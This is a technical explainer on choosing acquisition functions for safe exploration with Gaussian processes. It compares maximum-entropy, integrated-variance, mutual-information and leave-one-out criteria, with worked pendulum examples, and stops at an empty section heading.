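# Choosing an acquisition function for safe exploration with Gaussian processes: maximum-entropy, leave-one-out and bootstrap criteria

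## What does an acquisition function do, and why does safety complicate it?

Active learning is machine learning in which the system chooses its own training data. It suits problems where each data point takes time or effort to collect, such as an hour on a test bench or a run of a robot. In *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024) describe the aim as high accuracy from few labelled examples. In one of their applications, a fuel-injection system, the learner has to find out how the controls affect the pressure without letting it pass a critical threshold.

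The learner fits a model to its data, scores the candidates for the next measurement, takes the one with the highest score, then refits the model with the new result and repeats. The scoring rule is the acquisition function. It estimates how much each candidate would improve the model. Because the result isn't available yet, the estimate has to come from the current model, mostly from how uncertain that model is in different places.

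An acquisition function can turn uncertainty into a score in several ways. The maximum-entropy criterion scores an input by the uncertainty of the model's prediction there. The leave-one-out criterion uses the average change in the prediction when one training point is removed, and the bootstrap criterion uses the disagreement between two models, each fitted to a random half of the data. *SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues, 2022) proposed the leave-one-out and bootstrap criteria for systems in which some measurements are dangerous. One of its test systems is a pendulum that should avoid angles between 20 and 30 degrees.

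### Gaussian process regression

All three criteria need a model that reports its own uncertainty, and here that model is a Gaussian process (GP). A GP is a probability distribution over functions. Pick any finite set of inputs, and the function's values at those inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function gives the guess before any data, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs $x$ and $x'$. Tebbe and colleagues use the squared-exponential kernel, which is also the main example in Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*. For a single input variable it reads

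$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function typically deviates from the prior mean. The length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation between two function values falls as their inputs move apart. At a distance of three length-scales, the correlation is about 1 per cent.

Each measurement equals the true function value plus random noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Given the data, the prediction at a new input $x_*$ is a normal distribution whose mean and variance Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe (2020), in *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics*, write as

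$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} Y,$$

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

$Y$ is the column of measured values. $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of training inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix, so $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I$ adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry of $K$. The column $k_*$ holds the kernel values between $x_*$ and each training input, and $\top$ turns it into a row. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights that depend on how strongly $x_*$ correlates with each training input and how strongly those inputs correlate with one another. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the part the data explain.

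$Y$ does not appear in the second formula. With the kernel settings fixed, the variance depends on where the learner has measured and on nothing that it found there, which is why a learner can work out beforehand how much a planned measurement would reduce it. (In practice people usually choose $\sigma_f$, $\ell$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ by maximising the likelihood of the data, and the measured values come in by that route.)

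For example, suppose an experimenter clamps the pendulum at a chosen angle and measures the torque that holds it there. The Gaussian process has a prior mean of 0, a signal variance of 1, a length-scale of 5 degrees and a noise variance of 0.01. The only measurement so far is 0.5 at 15 degrees, so the matrix inverse in the formulas reduces to division by 1.01.

| Angle | Kernel value with 15° | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
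|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.000 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| 20° | 0.607 | 0.300 | 0.636 |
| 25° | 0.135 | 0.067 | 0.982 |

Two length-scales from the only data point, the prediction has almost gone back to the prior.

### Entropy and divergence

Differential entropy measures the spread of a continuous distribution. For a GP's prediction at $x_*$ it is

$$H(x_*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(2\pi e\,\sigma^2(x_*)\right),$$

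with the natural logarithm. The three angles in the table have entropies of −0.89, 1.19 and 1.41. A negative value is nothing odd; it only means a narrow distribution. Because the logarithm rises whenever its argument does, ranking single inputs by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by posterior variance.

The leave-one-out and bootstrap criteria compare two predictions for the same input, and for that they need the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a normal distribution $P$ with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and another, $Q$, with mean $\mu_2$ and variance $\sigma_2^2$,

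$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_2^2} + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2} - \log\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2} - 1\right].$$

The first term is the squared gap between the means divided by $Q$'s variance, so a given gap contributes more when $Q$ is narrow. The remaining terms compare the variances, and their sum is never negative because $\log x$ never exceeds $x-1$. The whole expression is zero only when both the means and the variances are equal.

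The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the means are equal and the variances are 1 for $P$ and 4 for $Q$, the divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is 0.32, while from $Q$ to $P$ it is 0.81. When there is no reason to put either distribution first, one can average the two directions, which gives 0.56 here. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues do this in the bootstrap criterion. They call the average the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that name normally refers to a different quantity, which compares each distribution with a mixture of the two.

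### From choosing points to steering a system

With a clamp, the experimenter can take the next measurement at any angle. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues call this the static problem, and their standard example is sensor placement, which means choosing a given number of sites from a finite list. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, but a greedy rule can approximate it by repeatedly adding the site with the highest entropy given the sensors already in place. Under the standard assumptions, the chosen sites provide at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the information in the best possible set.

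Once the clamp is removed, the task becomes learning a dynamics model, which predicts how the system moves. The model usually takes the current state and action as input and outputs the next state, with a separate GP for each coordinate of the state. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this setup. The pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity, and the action is a torque, so one GP predicts the angle one time step later and another predicts the angular velocity. To learn what a given torque does at 40 degrees and high speed, the learner first has to bring the pendulum to that state.

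Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, consider it unrealistic for most systems to let a learner choose states and actions freely. The learner can instead run a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, and record the resulting trajectory. Each run is called a rollout. The active-learning loop is then to plan an informative policy, roll it out and refit the model. Reichel and Hirche (2026), in *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes*, point out that this is circular, because planning a route into poorly known states requires a model of those states, which is what the rollout is meant to help learn.

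Some laboratory set-ups fall in between. In their pendulum simulations, Jagdt and colleagues distinguish static exploration, where the system resets after each step and the learner picks a new starting state, from dynamic exploration, where each plan must start where the last one ended.

Could the learner simply pick the most uncertain state and drive there? Buisson-Fenet and colleagues tried it. The target may be out of reach in the steps allowed, the steering relies on the very model that needs improving, and the choice of target takes no account of what the learner picks up on the way. Their alternative scores the whole trajectory. Over a horizon of $M$ steps, the learner looks for the actions $u_0,\dots,u_{M-1}$ that maximise

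$$\sum_{t=0}^{M-1} H(\hat{x}_t, u_t),$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the state that the GP's mean prediction gives for step $t$.

On a simulated pendulum, picking a target and then steering to it gave a prediction error of 5.8 and covered 22 per cent of the region of interest. Optimising the whole trajectory and replanning after every step cut the error to 1.4 and raised coverage to 46 per cent. A planner that looked only one step ahead did worst, with an error of 9.9 and coverage of 10.5 per cent. The advantage of replanning was smaller on two other systems. On a unicycle, the error was 3.1 for steering to a target and 2.9 for replanning, a difference well within the spread between runs. On a two-link robot arm, a pseudorandom test signal that ignored the model matched replanning, with an error of 5.2.

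The case for planning is stronger when interesting states take a coordinated series of actions to reach. In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) modelled soft robot arms with ensembles of neural networks instead of GPs. In simulation, torques drawn at random at each step tended to cancel out, so the arm stayed near its resting shape. Even with five times as much data, the model trained on random torques did much worse than the one trained with planned exploration on the harder of two reaching tasks.

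Summing scores along a path has a cost, which is double counting. Neighbouring states have correlated values, so a measurement at one reduces what there is to learn at the next, and a plain sum ignores this. Sukhija and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for information gain: a trajectory can yield no more than

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \sum_j \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_j^2(x_t,u_t)}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

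where $j$ runs over the coordinates of the state, and it may yield a good deal less. With a posterior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, two measurements at the same input contribute 4.6 to this sum, but the information they bring is only 2.65.

The choice of quantity to sum also matters. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues sum entropies, while Jagdt and colleagues sum posterior standard deviations. The two criteria rank single inputs identically but can rank trajectories differently. For example, suppose one two-step path has posterior variances of 1 and 0.01, and another has 0.25 at both steps. The standard deviations sum to 1.1 and 1.0, which favours the first path. Entropy favours the second, because it depends on the logarithm of the variance, and a single state with very low variance sharply lowers the sum.

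Cowen-Rivers and colleagues sum their scores with a discount, multiplying the score at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so later steps count for less. A policy can then accept a low-scoring step if it leads soon enough to a better one. *Receding Horizon Curiosity* (2019) gives a practical reason to credit every step and not only the destination: real trajectories soon drift away from planned ones and may never reach it. Reichel and Hirche account for this drift by computing a high-probability bound on the gap between the planned and true paths, and they end the plan when the bound reaches a set limit. Plans are therefore longer in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones.

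### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues distinguish the safety of the learned policy from the safety of the learning process. A learner could swing the pendulum through the forbidden band a thousand times during training and still finish with a policy that never enters it. This is harmless in a simulator, but on hardware, with something fragile in the way, each pass would be an accident. A learner that hardly moves the pendulum may never enter the band during training, yet its policy may do so the first time a task requires a longer swing.

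Safety guarantees that cover the learning process generally require prior knowledge of the system. Jagdt and colleagues assume a backup controller that can keep the system inside a known safe region. Other methods assume an initial safe policy or a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change from one state to the next. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues make no such assumptions but accept some safety violations during learning. Tebbe and colleagues keep a score that favors uncertain points and add an explicit limit on the probability of an unsafe measurement.

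A moving system has to stay safe along its whole trajectory, including the states it passes through on the way to the points the learner wants to measure. A pendulum at 19 degrees is outside the unsafe band, but if it is swinging fast towards 20 degrees and the available torque is too weak to stop it, it will still enter the band.

If the learner stays out of the forbidden band, it has no data from inside it. Its model therefore stays uncertain there, and an acquisition function that rewards uncertainty gives the band a high score. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues identify this as the basic conflict between entropy-based exploration and safety. The conflict gets worse as the learner collects more data outside the band. In the clamped-pendulum example, ten more measurements at 15 degrees cut the posterior variance there from about 0.01 to 0.001, but the variance at 25 degrees, in the middle of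 the band, stays at 0.98. The variance at 5 degrees is also 0.98, because 5 and 25 are equally far from 15, so the variance formula does not distinguish the harmless angle from the forbidden one.

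## Why does maximum-entropy exploration head for unvisited and often unsafe states?

Turning the posterior variance into an entropy doesn't help the learner tell 5 degrees from 25. Entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability density of the prediction. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

$$-\log p(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

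The average of $(y-\mu)^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so the last term averages to ½. Since ½ equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\log e$, the two terms combine into $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$, which does not depend on the mean. The learner therefore goes to the input with the largest posterior variance, whether the predicted torque there is 0.5 or 500.

When the kernel settings are fixed, the variance also does not depend on the measured values. Someone who places sensors by entropy can therefore choose all the sites before installing the first one, as Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) point out in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*.

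This is a serious defect in a dangerous system. Suppose the experimenter clamps the pendulum at 25 degrees and something breaks. The score at 25 degrees falls, but only as much as it would have after an uneventful measurement. At 30 degrees, the far end of the forbidden band, the posterior variance is now 0.63 whether or not anything broke, so 30 degrees still scores much higher than 15.

### Where the criterion comes from

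Statisticians developed maximum-entropy sampling to choose the points of an experiment. *Maximum Entropy* (2025), a help page for the statistics program JMP, cites Shewry and Wynn (1987) for the idea and describes the method as choosing the points that maximise the determinant of the correlation matrix of their responses. For two points with correlation $r$, the determinant is $1-r^2$. With the pendulum's kernel, this is 0.63 for two angles 5 degrees apart and almost exactly 1 for angles 15 degrees apart, so the rule spreads the points out.

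The justification for maximum-entropy exploration is an identity that *Maximum entropy sampling and optimal Bayesian experimental design* (Sebastiani and Wynn, 2000) applies to experiments in general. The joint entropy of a model's parameters and the observations equals the entropy of the observations plus the average entropy left in the parameters after observing. If the joint entropy is the same for every design, as it is when the noise has the same variance everywhere, the observations that are hardest to predict leave the least uncertainty about the parameters.

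In machine learning, the maximum-entropy criterion is often called ALM, for "Active Learning MacKay". MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, compared three criteria that differ in what they measure information about, such as the model's parameters or its predictions in a limited region. He noted that an information-based approach makes the design independent of the loss functions attached to later decisions. This is convenient for a scientist who doesn't yet know how the data will be used, but it also means that the score includes neither those losses nor any damage caused by taking a measurement. MacKay worried instead that all three criteria assume the true function is among those the model allows.

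### Why the chosen points lie at the edge

Krause and colleagues tested the criterion on temperature data from a laboratory in Berkeley and rainfall data from Washington and Oregon. In both cases, it selected sensor locations close to the border of the area.

Maximum-entropy selection tends to place sensors on the border of the space for two reasons. The model has to extrapolate at the border because measurements there lie on only one side, while an interior location can have them on every side. Also, the set with the highest entropy consists of sensors whose readings are as hard as possible to predict from one another, which usually means sensors as far apart as possible. Krause and colleagues object that a border sensor wastes information, because it measures the area around it and much of that area lies outside the space of interest.

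Suppose the clamp can hold the pendulum anywhere from 0 to 20 degrees and the experimenter has measured once, at 10 degrees. The posterior variance rises steadily on both sides of that measurement and reaches 0.98 at each end. The maximum-entropy criterion therefore picks either 0 or 20 degrees, which score equally, even though the forbidden band begins at 20 degrees.

It is odd that the criterion should do this, because it follows from a sensible aim. If $V$ is the set of all candidate locations and $A$ the set with sensors, then

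$$H(V\setminus A \mid A) = H(V) - H(A).$$

The left side is the uncertainty that remains at the locations without sensors. Because $H(V)$ is fixed, maximising the entropy of the chosen locations minimises this uncertainty. But the left side no longer includes a location once it has a sensor. If a site's temperature is unrelated to the temperature anywhere else, a sensor there removes that site's own uncertainty from the total and improves no other prediction, yet the entropy criterion still counts the full reduction.

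When mapping the temperature of a room, a preference for edges puts measurements along the walls and makes the map less accurate. On a machine, the same preference can lead to the most hazardous settings, because temperatures, pressures and speeds are often most extreme at the ends of the permitted range.

### Averaging uncertainty over a region

Mutual information corrects the credit for isolated sites. It measures how much the chosen sensors reduce uncertainty at the locations *without* sensors. Krause and colleagues add sensors one at a time, and each time they pick the location $y$ with the highest value of

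$$H(y \mid A) - H(y \mid \bar{A}),$$

where $\bar{A}$ contains all the other locations that have no sensor yet. The first term is the entropy criterion. The second subtracts whatever uncertainty about $y$ would remain if one knew all those other locations. For the isolated site the two terms are equal and the score is zero.

Before anything is measured, three candidate angles of 0, 5 and 10 degrees have equal entropies. But the mutual-information score is 0.51 at 5 degrees and 0.29 at the other two, because the middle value is easier to predict from its neighbours than an end value is.

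The temperature data came from 46 sensors, with three days used to build the model and two to test it. The rainfall data covered 167 regions over 45 years. Choosing sensor locations by mutual information gave better temperature predictions than choosing them by entropy in almost every comparison. For rainfall, choosing by entropy often took several extra sensors to reach the same accuracy. Krause and colleagues report no error bars because successive readings are correlated, so the usual calculation would have overstated the certainty of the results.

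Mutual information requires a good model of the whole space, whereas entropy requires one only at the chosen points. Statisticians in the 1990s preferred entropy partly for that reason, but Krause and colleagues reply that methods for fitting such models have since improved. Mutual information also takes more computation. In its basic form, the work of scoring one candidate grows with the cube of the number of candidate locations, whereas for entropy it grows with the cube of the number of sensors already placed.

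Integrated variance is the other main alternative. It takes the point $x_*$ that leaves the lowest average variance over a region,

$$\int \sigma^2(x_r \mid x_*, \text{data})\, d\mu(x_r),$$

where $x_r$ runs over the region and the weighting $\mu$ sets how much each part of it counts. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, trace the criterion to work on computer experiments in 1989 and list half a dozen names for it. One is ALC, for "Active Learning Cohn", after David Cohn. Cohn (1994), in *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, used it to choose training data for neural networks.

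On the clamped pendulum, with its range of 0 to 20 degrees, the integrated-variance criterion selects a point about 3.6 degrees in from either end. Measuring there lowers the average variance over the range from 0.56 to 0.31. The maximum-entropy criterion selects a point at the very end, where a measurement lowers the average variance only to 0.37.

Kontoudis and Otte, in *Adaptive Exploration-Exploitation Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, rate ALC as the most accurate predictor among the criteria they review, but also as computationally demanding, because the learner has to evaluate every candidate's effect on a set of reference points. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer reduce this computation by solving the integral exactly for many common kernels.

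These results are not conclusive evidence against entropy. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer found that integrated variance worked better for systems that change with the seasons, but entropy worked better when they removed the seasonal change. They suspect that which criterion works better depends on whether one refits the kernel settings during learning, as people in machine learning usually do and statisticians often don't. They describe this evidence as preliminary. Outside Gaussian process regression, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues argue in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, much as Krause and colleagues do, that a learner that maximises information about a model's parameters may collect data with little relevance to the predictions anyone wants.

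Either alternative would be safer only by accident, because both use the same variances as the entropy criterion, and with fixed kernel settings the measured values don't affect those variances. In the example, integrated variance stops short of 20 degrees because 20 degrees is the end of the range. If the range ran from 0 to 50 degrees and there were no data, it would start at the centre, 25 degrees, which is in the middle of the forbidden band. A designer can remove any credit for learning about the band by setting the weighting $\mu$ to zero inside it. However, that requires knowing where the band is, and a measurement just inside it could still score well by reducing the variance just outside.

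### Entropy as a guide for moving systems

Buisson-Fenet and colleagues used entropy for learning dynamics because mutual information is hard to compute for continuous states. They tested their methods on five simulated systems: the pendulum, the robot arm, the unicycle, a double pendulum on a cart, and the half-cheetah, a running robot with 18 state variables. Each method started from the same stable resting position and collected the same number of data points. The planners looked 15 steps ahead, or 10 for the half-cheetah, except for the one-step version.

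To measure coverage, Buisson-Fenet and colleagues divided a region of interest into cells and calculated the share that the system visited. They ran each method 100 times, except the replanning method, which they ran 10 times because it is slow to compute. The averages for the two larger systems were as follows.

| Method | Double pendulum: error | Double pendulum: coverage | Half-cheetah: error | Half-cheetah: coverage |
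|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom signal | 2.00 | 67% | 5.1 | 51% |
| Frequency sweep | 1.89 | 72% | 5.6 | 54% |
| Pick a target, then steer to it | 2.03 | 64% | 5.1 | 57% |
| Entropy, one step ahead | 1.92 | 68% | 5.4 | 67% |
| Entropy, whole plan carried out before refitting | 1.79 | 76% | 4.8 | 65% |
| Entropy, replanned at every step | 1.79 | 75% | 4.2 | 69% |

Replanning had a clear advantage on the half-cheetah, but on the double pendulum its gains were small compared with the variation between runs. The one-step planner covered nearly as much of the half-cheetah's region as replanning but produced one of the worst models, so visiting many states was not enough by itself. Carrying out a whole plan before refitting saves a lot of computation. It lost little accuracy on these two systems but more on the simple pendulum, where its error was 2.5, against 1.4 for replanning.

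These are good results for learning dynamics with entropy, but no state in any of the five systems was off limits. Coverage rises whenever the system enters a new cell, so entering a new cell that was dangerous would have counted as success.

### More safe data, a wider gap

As the number of measurements $n$ at 15 degrees increases, the variance there falls roughly as $1/n$, while the variance at 25 degrees stays at 0.98. The difference in entropy between the two angles therefore grows without limit, by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$, from 2.3 after one measurement to 3.5 after eleven.

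For single inputs the size of the gap doesn't matter, because the learner takes the highest score however narrow the lead. So even if data from outside the band do reduce the uncertainty inside it, the learner will head for the band once it knows everywhere else better. Exact values at 20 and 30 degrees, for instance, would bring the variance at 25 degrees down to 0.35. (A swinging pendulum could collect them only by passing through the band.)

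Along a trajectory the size matters a great deal. Each step through familiar states contributes a large negative entropy to the sum, and ten more measurements at 15 degrees lower the contribution of a step there by another 1.2. The pull away from known states gets stronger the better the learner knows them. Two changes to the score weaken it:

- Summing standard deviations, as Jagdt and colleagues do, keeps the gap per step below 1 in this example.
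- Scoring the entropy of the noisy measurement, instead of the entropy of the underlying function, adds the noise variance of 0.01 to every posterior variance and keeps the gap below about 2.3.

Neither change alters the ranking of single inputs, so the band stays at the top of the list.

### What refitting the kernel can change

Measured values do affect the score if the learner refits the kernel settings after each measurement. So when the settings are unknown, Krause and colleagues expect choosing locations one at a time to work better than choosing them all beforehand.

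Changes in the fitted length-scale can increase or reduce safety. If the pendulum hits an obstacle and the torque changes abruptly, the fitted length-scale will tend to shorten. If it falls from 5 degrees to 2.5, the variance at 20 degrees, given one measurement at 15, rises from 0.64 to 0.98. The model is then less certain about nearby angles, so their scores rise. Smooth readings tend to lengthen the length-scale and lower the variance. If it rises from 5 degrees to 10, the variance at 25 degrees falls from 0.98 to 0.64, although nobody has measured there.

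In both cases the fit depends on how abruptly the function changes, so it doesn't reflect danger in a region where the torque varies smoothly. The squared-exponential kernel also has a single length-scale for the whole range, so refitting it to data from one region changes the variance everywhere. With several inputs, it is common to fit one length-scale for each. Refitting can then remove the learner's preference for unvisited speeds, for example, if speed seems to have little influence on the outcome, but it still can't single out a particular region.

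Some kernels vary from place to place. Krause and colleagues fitted one to the laboratory temperatures from 10 sensors, and it predicted about as accurately as a uniform kernel fitted to data from 40. A kernel like this could capture the pendulum's erratic behaviour inside the forbidden band. The maximum-entropy criterion would then rank the band even higher, because erratic behaviour means more variance.

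Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer find that refitting the settings works better in practice than keeping them fixed. They also warn that refitting strongly affects all the methods they consider, including their safety, especially when data are scarce.

### When the criterion is harmless

Cohn first asks how to act "when the only goal is to learn as much as possible". The maximum-entropy criterion is a reasonable choice in that situation, for example when the worst outcome is a badly placed temperature sensor or a simulated robot falling over. It is also simple and takes little computation.

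The criterion is harmless on real hardware if every state the system can reach is safe. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues came close to this in simulation by limiting the control inputs and making sure each system had enough damping to stay reasonably stable in the region they explored. If some reachable states are unsafe, the designer can remove them from the list of candidates when their locations are known, or restrict the search to points that have a high probability of being safe under the model, as Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer do.

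A moving system can reach states that its motor is too weak to hold. A motor that can't hold the pendulum at 20 degrees can still swing it well past that angle by pushing back and forth in time with the swing, which builds up energy. The motor's weakness therefore doesn't keep the pendulum out of the forbidden band, and a planner that searches whole trajectories for high entropy is likely to find that sequence of pushes.

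## What does the leave-one-out criterion measure?

A planner that maximises entropy moves towards states where the learner has no data. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues wanted a score that decreases in such states. They reason that a learner under a safety constraint collects most of its data in safe states, so a candidate close to the data is probably safe too. They found that the leave-one-out criterion gave better-behaved exploration than the other score they proposed.

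To compute it, remove one measurement from the data set, work out how far the prediction at the candidate input changes, and put the measurement back. After doing this for each of the $n$ measurements, take the average:

$$\zeta(x_*) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{-i}(x_*)\,\|\,p(x_*)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the GP's prediction of the function value from all the data, and $p_{-i}$ is its prediction without measurement $i$. The kernel settings stay the same throughout.

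### What changes when a measurement goes

The formula is easiest to derive in the other direction, by adding measurement $i$ to the rest. The other measurements predict the reading $y_i$ with some mean $m_i$ and some variance $s_i^2$, which includes the noise. The difference $e_i = y_i - m_i$ is the leave-one-out residual. The standard rule for updating a normal distribution then gives

$$\mu = \mu_{-i} + g_i e_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_{-i}^2 - g_i^2 s_i^2,$$

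where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ describe the prediction at the candidate from all the data, and $\mu_{-i}$ and $\sigma_{-i}^2$ the prediction without measurement $i$. The factor $g_i$ is the covariance between $y_i$ and the function value at the candidate, given the other measurements, divided by $s_i^2$.

We can find $g_i$ more simply from the posterior mean, which is a weighted sum of the measurements. The weights are $w = A k_*$, where $A = (K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}$ is the inverse of the noisy kernel matrix. Neither $\mu_{-i}$ nor $m_i$ depends on $y_i$, so $y_i$ affects the prediction only through $g_i e_i$, which means its weight $w_i$ equals $g_i$. Removing measurement $i$ therefore shifts the mean by $w_i e_i$ and raises the variance by $w_i^2 s_i^2$.

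The residual and its variance also come straight from $A$:

$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{A_{ii}}, \qquad e_i = \frac{(AY)_i}{A_{ii}}.$$

Ginsbourger and Schärer (2021) trace these formulas to Dubrule (1983) in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances*. They state the formulas for exact measurements, but adding the noise variance to the diagonal of $K$ extends them to noisy ones.

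Putting both changes into the KL formula for normal distributions gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{-i}\,\|\,p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,r_i z_i^2 + r_i - \log(1+r_i)\,\right], \qquad r_i = \frac{w_i^2}{A_{ii}\,\sigma^2}, \qquad z_i = \frac{e_i}{s_i}.$$

The ratio $r_i$ is the proportional increase in variance at the candidate when measurement $i$ is removed, so $r_i = 1$ means the variance doubles. The standardised residual $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations between reading $i$ and the prediction from the other measurements. The score therefore depends on how much the prediction at the candidate relies on each measurement and on how surprising each reading was.

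As a check, suppose the experimenter with the clamped pendulum adds a reading of 0.4 at 10 degrees to the 0.5 at 15 degrees. From the 15-degree reading alone, the GP predicts 0.300 at 10 degrees, with a variance of 0.646 including noise, so the leave-one-out residual is 0.100. The new reading has a weight of 0.813 in the prediction at 5 degrees. Removing it should lower the mean there by 0.813 × 0.100 = 0.081 and raise the variance by 0.813² × 0.646 = 0.427. Refitting the GP without it gives the same changes, as the mean falls from 0.148 to 0.067 and the variance rises from 0.555 to 0.982.

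### Avoiding $n$ matrix inversions

The naive calculation inverts a new matrix for each measurement left out. One inversion takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, so $n$ of them take on the order of $n^4$. With 300 measurements, that is about 8 billion operations, compared with 27 million for a single inversion.

Block inversion avoids this. List measurement $i$ last, write $M$ for the noisy kernel matrix, and split $M$ and its inverse $A$ into blocks:

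$$M = \begin{bmatrix} M_0 & b \\ b^\top & c \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} P & q \\ q^\top & A_{ii} \end{bmatrix}.$$

$M_0$ is the noisy kernel matrix of the remaining measurements, and the task is to find its inverse. Because $MA = I$, the upper blocks satisfy

$$M_0 P + b q^\top = I, \qquad M_0 q + b A_{ii} = 0.$$

The equation on the right gives $b = -M_0 q / A_{ii}$. Substituting this into the equation on the left gives $M_0\,(P - q q^\top / A_{ii}) = I$, and so

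$$M_0^{-1} = P - \frac{q q^\top}{A_{ii}}.$$

The new inverse is part of the old one minus a correction that takes about $n^2$ operations. All $n$ corrections together take $n^3$, the same order as the one inversion that the GP needs anyway. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues add that one can spread these multiplications over several processors more easily than an inversion. (One line in the appendix of Cowen-Rivers and colleagues' preprint, repeated in the journal version, leaves out the division by $A_{ii}$. The full derivation that follows it has the division.)

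The lower blocks lead to the formula for $s_i^2$. They satisfy $b^\top q + cA_{ii} = 1$, and with $q = -M_0^{-1} b A_{ii}$ this becomes

$$\frac{1}{A_{ii}} = c - b^\top M_0^{-1} b,$$

which is the variance that the other measurements predict for $y_i$.

With the closed form, the learner doesn't need the reduced inverses. Once it has $A$ and the residuals, it can score a candidate from the weights alone. This takes about $n^2$ operations, the same order as computing the posterior variance. The shortcut requires fixed kernel settings. Refitting them for every omitted measurement would take $n$ separate fits.

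### Why the score vanishes far from the data

Moving the candidate changes $k_*$ but not $A$. If the kernel decays with distance, every entry of $k_*$ approaches zero as the candidate moves away from the data. So the weights $w = Ak_*$ approach zero, while the posterior variance approaches the prior variance $\sigma_f^2$. Each $r_i$ therefore goes to zero, and so does the score. This argument fails for a kernel that doesn't decay, such as a linear one.

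The closed form also shows how fast the score falls with distance from a reading. For small $r_i$, the difference $r_i - \log(1+r_i)$ is about $r_i^2/2$, which is proportional to the fourth power of the weight. The part from the shift in the mean is proportional to the square of the weight, so far from a reading it makes up almost all of the score. With the single reading of 0.5 at 15 degrees, the score is 0.0024 at 25 degrees and 0.000015 at 30 degrees.

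A measurement can score low even if it is close to the candidate. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues show that a measurement contributes nothing exactly when it has no covariance with the candidate once all the other measurements are known. A close measurement can nearly meet this condition if others nearby already supply the same information.

### Crowded and isolated measurements

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues say they want a measure that increases where training data are dense. The leave-one-out score rises as a candidate comes within range of the data, but among the data it falls as density increases. In a dense region, each measurement's neighbours provide nearly the same information, so removing one measurement barely changes the prediction.

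With one reading at 15 degrees, the score at that angle is about 60, because removing it multiplies the variance by 101. A second reading at the same angle typically reduces the score to about 0.6.

Suppose ten of eleven readings are at 15 degrees and one is at 25 degrees, in the middle of the forbidden band. The score at 15 degrees is about 0.05 if the ten readings scatter as the noise variance implies. At 25 degrees it is at least 4.2, whatever the reading there. The learner would therefore go back into the forbidden band, even though the safe data are ten times as abundant, as the criterion's justification assumes.

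A surprising reading makes this worse, because the leave-one-out score, unlike the entropy, depends on the readings. The squared standardised residual multiplies $r_i$, so an odd reading raises the score. If the torque at 25 degrees were three standard deviations from what the other readings predicted, the score there would be about 44. If something broke and gave a strange reading, the learner would be drawn back to the same place.

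It is hard to tell from the formula how often this happens to a moving system. A rollout records many states in a row, so most have close neighbours from the same run, but states are further apart in a fast swing than in a slow one. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues also combine the score with a separate constraint on the safety cost, and they attribute the greater abundance of safe data to that constraint.

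Ginsbourger and Schärer illustrate the same failure to account for crowded data when leave-one-out is used to check a model's accuracy. They placed 20 measurements in ten tight pairs along a line. Leaving out one measurement at a time gave small errors everywhere, because the model could still predict each omitted point from its partner. They call the method "completely myopic" in this case. Leaving out both points in a pair together reflected the model's errors much better.

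For a group of measurements $G$, their formula for the residuals is

$$e_G = (A_{GG})^{-1}(AY)_G,$$

where $A_{GG}$ is the part of $A$ with rows and columns in $G$. One could build an acquisition function in the same way and leave out a whole rollout at a time. It would still avoid a fresh inversion of the full matrix for each group, though Ginsbourger and Schärer find that the speed advantage over direct calculation shrinks steeply as the groups get larger and fewer.

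### Does the score measure what a query would teach?

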